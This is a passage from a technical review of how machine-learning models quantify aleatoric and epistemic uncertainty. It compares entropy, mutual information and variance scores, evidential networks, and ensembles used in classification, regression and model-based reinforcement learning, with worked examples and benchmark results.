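| Detecting similar but unfamiliar images | 0.18 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 |
| The regret test repeated with another random seed | 0.93 |

A method's position in a benchmark of unfamiliar images therefore barely predicted how well it identified avoidable loss on familiar ones. The high correlation for selective prediction is partly an artefact of the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69 per cent of the total loss, so ranking images by regret was almost the same as ranking them by total loss. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full distribution of human answers, the networks made fewer avoidable errors and the two tests could rank methods differently. On one dataset of tree photographs, the correlation fell to 0.25.

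They also prove a result for systems that must keep both their average loss and their average regret below set limits. To answer as many inputs as possible, such a system should rank them by

(1 − λ) · AU + λ · EU

with λ between 1/2 and 1 and the true values of AU and EU. Setting λ to 1/2 gives the same order as total uncertainty, and setting it to 1 gives EU alone. Current methods barely benefit from the combination. On the two datasets where loss and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum came only 4 and 9 per cent closer to the optimum than the better of the two estimates alone.

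### Subjective risk

Alamri and colleagues derive the same family of scores in the opposite direction. Normally, outcomes come from the world and the loss applies to the model's forecast. In their subjective risk, outcomes come from the model and the loss applies to the true distribution θ*, as if it were the forecast. Averaged over Q, this risk has three parts:

subjective risk = D(μ‖θ*) + E[D(θ‖μ)] + E[−G(θ)]

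They call these parts the bias, the variance and the generalised entropy. Only the bias depends on the truth. The variance is the same EU as before, and the generalised entropy is the same AU.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the loss is the squared error for heads. With a uniform belief, the bias is 0.16, the variance 0.083 and the generalised entropy 0.167. For someone certain that the coin is fair, the values are 0.16, 0 and 0.25. The three terms sum to 0.41 in both cases, so the second person is just as wrong on average but has no epistemic uncertainty.

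Alamri and colleagues treat the bias as an external check on the model, not as part of its uncertainty. Others count it as epistemic uncertainty because a better model could remove it. Either way, a score computed from Q alone cannot include the bias, because Q does not contain θ*.

They also argue that the axioms proposed for epistemic scores are really constraints on the geometry of the loss. For a narrow belief about a coin,

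EU ≈ ½ G″(μ) · Var(θ)

where G″ is the second derivative of G. With squared error, G″ is constant, so position makes no difference. With log loss, it is 1/(μ(1 − μ)), which is why MI fails the shift axiom. The natural scale for log loss is the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). On this scale, the centred interval has a length of 1.69 and the shifted interval 1.94, although both have a width of 0.4 in probability.

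For a coin, the shift axiom therefore amounts to choosing squared error among all smooth losses. The uniform axiom is stricter. The two-point belief is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform one, so if the scores are finite, the uniform belief can score as high as the two-point belief only if G is a straight line. Knowing θ would then never reduce the expected loss. The uniform axiom is therefore incompatible with defining epistemic uncertainty as avoidable loss, whichever loss is used.

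### The same disagreement in two deployments

Whether disagreement counts as epistemic also depends on what an engineer deploys. In the earlier example of three networks with an MI of 0.227 bits, Alamri and colleagues count the disagreement as epistemic if the engineer still has to choose one network, but as part of the forecast's entropy if the engineer deploys the average of all three. The total subjective risk is the same in both cases.

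Disagreement between ensemble members can even be desirable. When Alamri and colleagues average the ensemble's risk over possible training sets, disagreement appears with a minus sign, as diversity that offsets the variance of the individual members. Other things being equal, an engineer building an ensemble wants more disagreement, although the same amount would be a warning to someone about to deploy a single member.

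The example shows that a formula alone does not determine how to interpret it, but it does not show that an averaged ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one of the three outputs is correct and nobody knows which. Forecasting with the average then has a loss 0.227 bits higher than forecasting with the correct output. MI is therefore the avoidable loss of the averaged ensemble when the loss is applied to the model's forecast in the usual way. The subjective account, however, removes the epistemic term for this deployment.

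### What more data would save

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) agree that uncertainty should be derived from a decision and its loss, but they want to replace the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that researchers use the two terms for too many different things, including a model's uncertainty, its accuracy and the randomness of the data.

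The derivation starts with the expected loss of the best action under the model's current forecast. The next step is to ask how much this loss would fall, on average, if the model received more data. That reduction depends on which data the model will receive and how it will learn from them. For example, a classifier that will see a million more daytime photographs may remain just as uncertain about night scenes. Q alone therefore does not determine the reducible part of the model's uncertainty.

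MI is at best an estimate of this reduction, because the model must predict its own future data. For the uniform belief about a coin's bias, MI is 0.279 bits, but enough tosses will reduce the entropy of the forecast by 1 bit if the coin has two heads and not at all if it is fair. The 0.279 bits is correct only as an average over coins whose biases really are uniformly distributed.

Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error in simple models that were certain to learn the truth eventually. With little data, MI was often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, and was closer to the information that the next observation would actually give about the parameters. The next few labels matter more in active learning than what infinite data would reveal, which may explain why MI beat the entropy of the prediction in their active learning tests, even though entropy was the better estimate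 of the long-run fall.

They conclude that engineers cannot tell from uncertainty alone whether a model deserves trust, and must also compare its predictions with real outcomes. This applies to every score in this family, because the expected reduction in loss is calculated under Q and is wrong if Q is wrong.

### Users with different losses

A score derived from one loss may mislead someone whose task has a different loss. The 0–1 score for a coin with a bias θ between 0.6 and 1 is zero, which is correct for someone betting at even odds. But someone offered a bet on heads that is worth taking only if θ exceeds 0.8 would gain from learning θ.

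One reply is to store Q rather than a single score, so that each user can apply their own loss to the same samples with little extra computation. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that two decision-makers with the same beliefs may have different uncertainties if their losses differ. This seems right if the score is meant to guide action, though it makes published scores harder to compare.

The reply is weaker when nobody knows the loss in advance, as with a general-purpose model. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention treating the loss itself as random. For two classes, variance and MI already do something similar. Consider a user whose losses make it best to act when the probability of heads exceeds a threshold t. Any convex G is a weighted mixture of the functions for such users, with weight G″(t) on each threshold, so its EU is the same mixture of their expected savings. Variance weights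 all thresholds equally. MI gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), and the 0–1 score counts only t = 1/2.

A user who does not know the threshold can therefore use variance or MI as a compromise, depending on whether extreme thresholds are likely to matter. Neither is neutral, since for a user who does know their threshold, both include reductions in loss that only users with other thresholds would get.

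## Continuous outcomes and learned dynamics models

A robot that plans its own movements has to predict continuous values, such as positions and speeds, rather than classes. Variance and mutual information (MI) both work for continuous outcomes, and they still correspond to squared error and log loss, respectively. Both scores are bounded for classes, but for continuous outcomes variance can grow without limit, while the MI of an ensemble remains bounded.

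### Splitting the variance of a number

Suppose each of M networks predicts the next position of a robot arm as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean mᵢ and variance σᵢ². The first-order distribution θ is now given by the pair (mᵢ, σᵢ²), and Q puts weight 1/M on each pair. The law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

where Y is the position and m̄ is the average of the means. The first term, the mean of the variances, measures AU. The second, the variance of the means, measures EU. If three networks predict 10, 12 and 14 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, AU is 1 cm² and EU is 2.67 cm².

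In evidential regression, a single network outputs the four parameters (γ, ν, α, β) of a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution. This second-order distribution gives σ² an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Given σ², it makes the mean m Gaussian around γ, with variance σ²/ν. When α is above 1, the two scores are

AU = β/(α − 1)

EU = β/(ν(α − 1))

The parameter ν acts as a count of observations, because the average of ν measurements with noise variance σ² has variance σ²/ν. The ratio of AU to EU is therefore ν, as it is α₀ for a Dirichlet. With α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 4, AU is 1 and EU is 0.25. Treating ν as a measure of evidence assumes that training makes it reflect the amount of data, which is doubtful.

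### Entropy and units

For a continuous outcome, entropy becomes differential entropy, taken over the outcome instead of over θ. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it is ½ ln(2πeσ²), or about 1.42 + ln σ nats. For a position with a σ of 10 cm, this is −0.88 nats in metres and 3.72 nats in centimetres. The entropy-based measures of TU and AU can thus be negative, and their values depend on the units.

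MI is never negative and does not depend on the outcome's units. Changing from metres to centimetres adds ln 100 to both of the entropies whose difference is MI, so the change cancels. Variance is also never negative, but the same change of units multiplies it by 10,000. A robot's state may combine metres with radians, so an engineer who sums variances over it must first decide how to scale them.

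MI also covers uncertainty about the noise. For the Normal-Inverse-Gamma example above, MI is 0.196 nats. Of this, ½ ln(1 + 1/ν), or 0.112 nats, comes from not knowing the mean, and the rest comes from not knowing σ².

### The ceiling on mutual information

Suppose two equally weighted networks predict Gaussians centred at d and −d, both with standard deviation σ. The variance score is d². MI depends only on the ratio r = d/σ:

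MI = r² − E[ln cosh(r² + rZ)]

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The table gives the results for σ = 1, with MI in nats.

| d/σ | Variance score | MI | ½ ln(1 + d²/σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.633 | 0.805 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.689 | 1.151 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.693 | 2.308 |

From d = 3σ to d = 10σ, the variance score rises elevenfold, while MI rises by less than 1 per cent. MI measures how much an outcome reveals about which network it came from. Once the two bell curves barely overlap, a single outcome identifies the network almost with certainty, so moving the curves further apart adds almost no information.

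Epistemic uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the ensemble's prediction minus the average entropy of its members, is at most ln M for M equally weighted networks. This is because the entropy of the outcome cannot exceed the joint entropy of the outcome and the member's index, which is the average entropy of the members plus ln M. Berry and Meger (2023) use this inequality to bound the entropy of an ensemble in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*. The limit is 0.69 nats for two networks, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten, however much they disagree.

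The ceiling comes from having a finite number of members. If Q instead gives the mean a Gaussian distribution with variance e², MI is ½ ln(1 + e²/σ²), which grows slowly but without limit. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) derives a similar expression as a rough upper bound on MI by replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same variance. The last column of the table shows that this approximation works well up to about d = σ but does not level off at the ceiling for larger d. Pairwise KL, which equals d²/σ² in this example, has no ceiling either.

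Ensembles that predict many outputs reach the ceiling at a smaller disagreement per output. If two networks disagree by d = σ on each of nine outputs with independent noise, their MI is 0.689 nats, the same as for d = 3σ on one output. Dynamics models of many simulated robots have more than nine outputs.

Reducing the noise also raises MI. If d stays at 1 cm and σ falls from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, MI rises from 0.111 to 0.633 nats, while the variance score stays at 1 cm². This increase suits active learning, because a less noisy observation gives more information about which network is right. It is less useful for keeping a robot 10 cm away from a wall, because the networks' predictions still differ by 2 cm. In a nearly deterministic environment, the predicted noise may be so small that MI is close to its maximum almost everywhere.

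The ceiling does not affect a system that only stops when the score passes a threshold well below ln M. But a planner that has to choose the least uncertain of several bad plans cannot rank them by MI if all of them are near the ceiling.

MI is also harder to compute than variance, because the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula. Berry and Meger bound MI from below and above with two formulas that need only the distances between pairs of members. For the two networks above, the formulas give 0.219 and 0.566 nats when d = σ, and 0.566 and 0.693 when d = 2σ. Both formulas have an upper limit of ln M.

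Berry and Meger also show that how a score is estimated can matter more than which score is used. They used active learning to model a simulated humanoid with 257 outputs. With so many outputs, choosing data by an MI estimate from random samples worked worse than choosing at random. After 100 rounds, the test error was 3.4 with the upper formula, 6.6 with random choice, and 10.7 with the sampled MI estimate.

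### Disagreements that leave the means equal

The variance score depends only on the members' means. If two networks both predict 12 cm, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm and the other with 5 cm, EU is zero, even though only the second implies a serious chance of hitting something 5 cm away.

Networks can even agree on both mean and variance while predicting different distributions. One may predict that a car will pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and another that it will most likely drive straight at it. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, use MI to detect such cases. Each of their networks predicts a mixture of Gaussians. They compute a lower bound on MI by subtracting an upper bound on the networks' average entropy from a lower bound on the entropy of the mean prediction. In three tests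 with several possible outcomes per input, choosing data by this bound matched or beat every alternative they tried, including variance.

The bound is suitable for ranking inputs but not for reporting an amount of uncertainty. If all ensemble members predict the same single Gaussian, MI is zero, but the bound's formula gives −0.153 nats per output, or about −3 nats for 20 outputs.

### Axioms for regression

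*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) adapts the classification axioms to numerical outcomes. It drops the uniform axiom, because an unbounded range has no uniform distribution, and requires EU to be highest when Q has infinite variance. Spreads and shifts apply to parameters such as m and σ² instead of probabilities.

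| Requirement | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are never negative | Yes | Only EU |
| EU is zero only if θ is known | No | Yes |
| EU is highest when Q has infinite variance | Yes, with conditions | No |
| If θ is known, AU rises with the noise variance | Yes | For many common families |
| A mean-preserving spread always raises EU | No | Yes, for Gaussians |
| A shift leaves EU unchanged | Yes, with conditions | No |

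The conditions require the expected outcome to be a linear function of one of the parameters, as it is for a Gaussian. Even then, the "yes" for infinite variance does not always hold. If the mean is known and only the belief about σ² has infinite variance, the variance score is zero because it ignores noise. Variance fails the second and fifth requirements for the same reason.

In a toy example, Bülte and colleagues fit an ensemble to synthetic data and compute both sets of measures. The entropy-based AU is negative for some inputs, which they regard as a major drawback because negative uncertainty has no natural interpretation. This objection is fair for AU and TU but does not apply to EU.

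The counterexample for infinite variance uses an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. A belief with infinite variance gets an epistemic uncertainty of 0.37, lower than the 0.52 for a belief with finite variance.

Their example of a shift uses a Gaussian with known mean and unknown variance σ². Moving a uniform belief about σ² from [0.5, 1.5] to [4, 5] lowers the entropy-based EU from 0.0226 to 0.0010 nats, which matches the values they report. They call such a drop counterintuitive because the spread of the belief has not changed. But σ² can vary by a factor of 3 in the first interval and only 1.25 in the second, so someone who thinks about noise in ratios would expect the score to fall.

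The entropy-based EU in this analysis is the members' average KL divergence from a Gaussian with their averaged parameters. It differs from MI, which measures divergence from the true mean prediction, a mixture. For the two networks centred at d and −d, the paper's score is d²/(2σ²), or 50 nats when d = 10σ, compared with 0.693 for MI. It equals MI plus the extra loss from replacing the mixture with the single Gaussian. Using the paper's formula for ensembles therefore avoids the ceiling, but EU and AU no longer add up to TU. In the same example, the averaged Gaussian has the same entropy as each member, so TU equals AU although EU is positive.

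Bülte and colleagues find that variance satisfies more of their axioms and is easier to interpret. Variance is a reasonable choice when only the expected outcome matters, but it is risky when the danger comes from rare outcomes far from the mean, because those also depend on the noise.

### Training on simulated experience

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns partly from experience that a model simulates. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a chain of these predictions is called a rollout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent searching for high predicted rewards can exploit the model's errors. To address this, it recommends training an ensemble and using the variance score, summed over the state's dimensions.

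Engineers use this score in opposite ways. *SOMBRL* (2025) rewards the agent for visiting states where the models disagree, so that it collects data there. A cautious system avoids those states or discards simulated data from them. For example, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) cuts off a rollout when its epistemic score passes a threshold.

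They rely on Infoprop, a method from Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Infoprop treats the members' predictions as noisy readings of one true prediction and combines them into a single Gaussian. It then asks how well a simulated next state would pin down the real one. With one output, noise variance s² and variance of the means e², the remaining variance is

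s²e²/(s² + e²)

The epistemic score is the entropy of a Gaussian with this variance, computed after rounding states to a grid so that perfect agreement gives zero. A rollout stops when the score for one step or the total over all steps is too high.

This score also levels off as e grows. With s = 1, the remaining variance is 0.9 when e = 3 and 0.99 when e = 10. Unlike MI, it falls as the noise shrinks. With e = 1, reducing s from 2 to 0.5 lowers the remaining variance from 0.8 to 0.2. This happens because Infoprop assumes the combined prediction is unbiased, so in a nearly deterministic environment it treats the real next state as almost known even if the members disagree. The assumption is plausible only where the model has plenty of data, so the method needs a threshold on each step.

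With Infoprop, a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Infoprop rollouts to train a safety filter, which replaces an agent's unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. The filter learns to avoid uncertain regions as well as known failures. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that the filter reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected cost of failures, although it offers no strict guarantee. These results are evidence for the whole system rather than for a particular formula for EU.

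### Why one-step scores mislead over long rollouts

A one-step score measures disagreement about the next state, given the current state. Over a long rollout, small errors can add up in ways that the one-step scores do not reflect.

Suppose an object drifts at a constant but unknown speed, and the ensemble members' estimates of its movement per step have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. After 50 steps, their predicted positions have a standard deviation of 5 cm, because each member repeats the same error at every step. Adding up the 50 one-step variances treats the errors as independent and gives a standard deviation of only 0.7 cm. The common practice of picking a random member at each step also treats the errors as independent. It makes the environment look more random than it is, as Frauenknecht and colleagues found in a simple random walk.

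The scores can also fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress camera images into a short internal description, called a latent state, and predict how it changes. They trained these models on four simulated control tasks and measured disagreement among five one-step predictors during 50-step rollouts. To measure the true error, they carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared body positions.

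When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement between the predictors started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the error in body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues explain that the simulated states drift towards regions with plenty of training data, where the predictors agree, even though the real system has gone elsewhere. The models also overestimated rewards, perhaps because a trained agent's familiar states tend to have high rewards. Stopping a rollout when its accumulated disagreement gets too high would not reliably catch these errors, because each later step adds little to the total.

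For comparison, Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble that predicts joint positions and speeds directly. Its predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high, so a threshold on disagreement could have detected the instability. The comparison uses selected rollouts in one environment, and they present the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) provides partial support from a different kind of latent model. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for actions typical of the task, but 0.027 for random actions. Predicted states again moved towards the training data, although a prespecified test did not confirm the full pattern of drift. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

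A low score late in a rollout therefore means only that the members agree about what follows from the simulated state, and is not evidence that the real system would be in that state.

### Scoring the whole future in a power network

One way to avoid adding up steps is to score a prediction of the total future reward, called the return. In reinforcement learning, the network that predicts the return is called the critic. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* uses an ensemble of critics to control a simulated electricity grid, and each critic outputs a distribution of returns.

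The method averages these distributions quantile by quantile: the median of the result is the average of the medians, and so on. EU is the average squared Wasserstein distance of the critics' distributions from the result. If the distributions are Gaussian, this simplifies to

EU = Var(mᵢ) + Var(σᵢ)

The first term is the ordinary variance score, and the second measures how much the networks disagree about the noise. For the two networks that both predict 12 cm, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 5 cm, the new score is 6.0 cm², while the variance score is zero. The new score has no upper bound, since it equals d² for networks centred at d and −d. Like variance, it depends on the units.

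The score was tested on a network with 907 connection points, under conditions such as unusual demand, changed sunlight and manipulated sensors. With 11 critics, it detected unfamiliar conditions with an AUROC of 0.986, barely above the 0.977 of a standard density estimate. It was much better than four conventional detectors at identifying which unfamiliar conditions reduced reward. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while theirs were between −0.16 and −0.22. Conditions can be unusual without affecting the return, and a score computed from predicted returns can stay low in those cases.

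When the score is high, a slower but more dependable optimiser takes over from the learned controller. With one threshold, the optimiser took over in 75.8 per cent of test episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the excess cost from breaking operating limits in critical states. Choosing the same share of episodes at random might be expected to remove about three quarters of that cost, so the score helped, but much of the benefit came from using the optimiser so often.

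The size of the score depends partly on a training bonus for critics whose average predictions differ. A larger bonus would produce more disagreement from the same data. According to the paper, raw scores from separately trained ensembles are also not comparable, so the threshold is calibrated separately for each ensemble.

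## When the second-order distribution itself is unreliable

Every epistemic score is computed from Q, so a badly trained predictor makes all of them misleading. An ordinary probability forecast is easy to check. For example, a 70 per cent forecast of rain is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with that forecast. Q is harder to learn and to check because it describes a belief about θ, and training data contain outcomes but never θ.

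### Why single outcomes are not enough

Suppose someone whose belief is Q reports a second-order distribution R, which may differ from Q, and pays a loss L(R, k) if the outcome is k. Their expected loss is

Σ μₖ L(R, k)

where μ is the mean prediction under Q. No other property of Q appears in the formula. The tested coin and the stranger's coin both have a mean of 1/2, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If a uniform R is the best report about the stranger's coin, it is also a best report about the tested one. No loss on single outcomes can therefore make honesty the only best policy for every belief.

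For ordinary forecasts, strictly proper scoring rules such as log loss make an honest report the unique best choice. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a counterpart for second-order distributions. They report that none exists within a large class of losses, though their results don't completely exclude one. One of their theorems is too strong, because it also rules out losses that an honest report minimises, but not uniquely. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets the theorem's conditions, and an honest report minimises it. Every other report with the same mean also minimises it, so this loss doesn't help in learning Q.

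Estimating Q by the usual statistical methods would require a sample of different θs for the same input, but each input has only one θ. Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences how much epistemic uncertainty remains.

Ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods don't train Q on a loss of this kind, so the argument does not apply to them, but they can still get Q wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg cite comparisons in which approximations that need little compute often gave substantially different results from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very compute-intensive way of sampling from the posterior.

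### How a penalty sets the pseudo-count

Many evidential networks learn Q by minimising the average loss of a θ drawn from it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that this favours false certainty. With log loss or squared error, forecasting the mean of Q is never worse on average than forecasting a random draw, so the loss is lowest when Q puts all its weight on one value. For a coin, that value is 0.6 after six heads in ten tosses and 1 after a single toss that lands heads, and either way the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero.

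To prevent this, engineers add a penalty for each training example, equal to λ times the KL divergence of Q from the uniform distribution. Let pₖ be the share of tosses with outcome k. With log loss, the average over the tosses is

E[−Σ pₖ ln θₖ] + λ · KL(Q‖uniform)

The density that minimises this is proportional to the product of the terms θₖ^(pₖ/λ), which is a Dirichlet distribution with

αₖ = 1 + pₖ/λ and α₀ = K + 1/λ

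The number of tosses does not appear, whereas Bayes' rule with a uniform prior adds 1 to αₖ each time outcome k occurs. The table compares the two for a coin that lands heads in 60 per cent of tosses.

| Method | Tosses | Parameters | Vacuity | Variance of θ | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1 | any number | (1.6, 1.4) | 0.667 | 0.062 | 0.140 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | any number | (7, 5) | 0.167 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
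| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | any number | (61, 41) | 0.020 | 0.0023 | 0.0049 |
| Bayes' rule | 10 | (7, 5) | 0.167 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Bayes' rule | 1,000 | (601, 401) | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

With λ = 0.1, the penalised loss happens to give the Bayesian answer for ten tosses, but it gives the same answer for a thousand. The choice of λ therefore determines every score for this coin. Using squared error changes the shape of Q, but Q still does not depend on the number of tosses. A network flexible enough to choose Q separately for each kind of input behaves the same way, whether it has seen five examples of that kind or five thousand. This effect underlies the proof by Carlotti and colleagues that a hyperparameter fixes α₀.

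Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a second-order loss: expected epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, and Q should converge on the true θ. They prove that a penalised loss fails the first if λ is too small and the second if λ is too large, but acknowledge that their theorems may not cover some values in between. In the coin example, log loss has no such gap, because any fixed λ above zero keeps α₀ constant however much data accumulate.

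Their simulations are weaker evidence than the proofs. With no penalty, Q collapsed to a single value at every sample size, as predicted. With λ = 1, however, the entropy of Q for a fair coin fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, which should not happen if the penalty applies to every example. The entropy was also the same, 6.53 bits, for λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and λ = 10 with 10,000. One would expect this pattern from a single penalty on the whole sample, so the simulations seem to have used a different loss from the one in the theorems.

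One remedy is to reduce λ as the data grow. Bengs and colleagues object that the uncertainty would still come from outside the learner. This objection is weak for a coin, because setting λ = 1/N, where N is the number of tosses, reproduces Bayes' rule exactly. It is stronger for a network, because N would have to be the number of training examples relevant to a particular input, and nobody knows that number.

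### Comparing Q with retrained networks

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) proposes a reference distribution for judging Q. If we drew many training sets of the same size and trained an ordinary network on each, the networks' predictions for a given input would vary. The distribution of those predictions is the reference. Ideally, an evidential network would output a Q close to it, despite seeing only one training set.

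They tested this on a synthetic problem with one input, x, and two classes. Training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. To estimate the reference, they trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples. The evidential networks had the same architecture but output the two parameters of a Beta distribution.

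Networks trained on the average loss without a penalty produced distributions far narrower than the reference. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues also tried other values of λ up to 0.5, but the distance from the reference remained fairly large.

Some evidential methods apply the loss to the mean prediction instead of averaging it over Q. This no longer rewards false certainty, but it leaves the amount of uncertainty undetermined. For example, Dirichlets with parameters (7, 5) and (700, 500) have the same mean, so they have the same loss. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks this way on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely. Adding a penalty made the runs agree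 more closely, but only because it favoured some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Evidential regression has the same problem. The earlier Normal-Inverse-Gamma example, with α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 4, has an AU of 1 and an EU of 0.25. Changing β to 1.25 and ν to 1 gives exactly the same predictive distribution for the outcome, but AU and EU are now both 0.625. The split between AU and EU therefore cannot be determined from outcomes, and depends on the penalty or on chance.

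Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget. For a given λ, training fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples, and the network can only distribute it among them. They conclude that the scores are, at best, meaningful relative to one another. This would explain why evidential networks can do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which only requires ranking inputs by score, even though the scores do not measure the amount of epistemic uncertainty.

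The reference distribution reflects how much predictions vary between training sets, not how far they all are from θ, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the truth. With a two-headed coin, every training set contains only heads, so every ordinary estimate is 1 and the reference has no spread, even if each training set is a single toss. Someone who started with a uniform belief and saw one head would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 for θ. A mismatch with the reference therefore shows that Q misdescribes sampling variation, but a belief about θ might reasonably express other things.

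### Different approximations, different divisions

In early experiments, Wimmer and colleagues showed how much the division into AU and EU depends on the source of Q. They compared ensembles of ten networks with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network and draws ten samples from it. The datasets included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic images.

As the training data increased from 1 to 100 per cent of the available images, total and epistemic uncertainty generally fell, as expected. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty (AU) also started high and fell in three of four cases, although more training data do not make the images less ambiguous. Some change in the estimate is unavoidable because it is an average over Q, which changes as data accumulate.

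Wimmer and colleagues then trained both methods to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on shapes increasingly close to squares. With the ensemble, AU rose, roughly as they expected. With the Laplace approximation, most of the added uncertainty was EU, and AU stayed almost unchanged. Both results are defensible. The added uncertainty could be AU because a square is ambiguous between the two classes, or EU because the training set contained only clearly tall or wide rectangles, which left the location of the boundary unclear.

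Random polygons, which belonged to neither class, raised almost only epistemic uncertainty with the Laplace approximation, but raised both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the ensemble. Total uncertainty was about five times higher with the Laplace approximation, so a cut-off chosen for one method would again not work for the other.

### Do estimates of AU and EU measure different things?

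If AU and EU estimates always rise and fall together, reporting both adds little. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* found in 2022 that the two estimates interact. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, measured the effect on a larger scale. For all twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution on ImageNet, the rank correlation between average entropy and MI was at least 0.78. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. High rank correlations also appear in applications, reaching 0.91 for one model in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025).

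Some of the correlation may be real, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a model knows less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues took the disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty and found that its correlation with the models' epistemic scores was at most 0.45. They concluded that the rest of the 0.78 came from the method of splitting the uncertainty.

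de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. If the true AU and EU are correlated across a dataset, good estimates of them must be correlated too. This is right for estimates that follow the truth closely, but it does not explain why the estimates should be more strongly correlated than the quantities they measure.

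They instead change one source of uncertainty at a time. They vary the amount of training data to change EU, then randomise a growing share of the labels to change AU. Each estimate should correlate with the loss of accuracy in its own experiment but not in the other. Without the second requirement, total uncertainty would pass the test even though it doesn't separate EU from AU, because it would correlate with the loss of accuracy in both experiments. The table gives the size of the correlations for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, with scores based on MI and on pairwise KL.

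| Estimate and experiment | Ideal | MI | Pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, less training data | 1 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| EU, noisier labels | 0 | 0.015 | 0.687 |
| AU, noisier labels | 1 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| AU, less training data | 0 | 0.947 | 0.953 |

MI passed both of its tests, but the AU estimate failed one because it also changed with the amount of data. In de Jong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, estimated AU rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had usually seen it fall. Training length may explain the difference, because de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller datasets to avoid underfitting. Networks trained for a long time on few examples tend to be overconfident, which lowers their average entropy.

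These correlations compare averages over a whole test set at a handful of settings, so they can easily be close to 1. They also do not measure the size of an effect, so an AU estimate that rises by 1 per cent in step with accuracy gets the same correlation as one that doubles. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on averages does not guarantee that the estimates separate for individual inputs, which a system needs when deciding whether to defer.

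The results were much worse for three networks that de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The epistemic scores were very small, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the source of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. Pretraining may also have affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where the models were trained from scratch.

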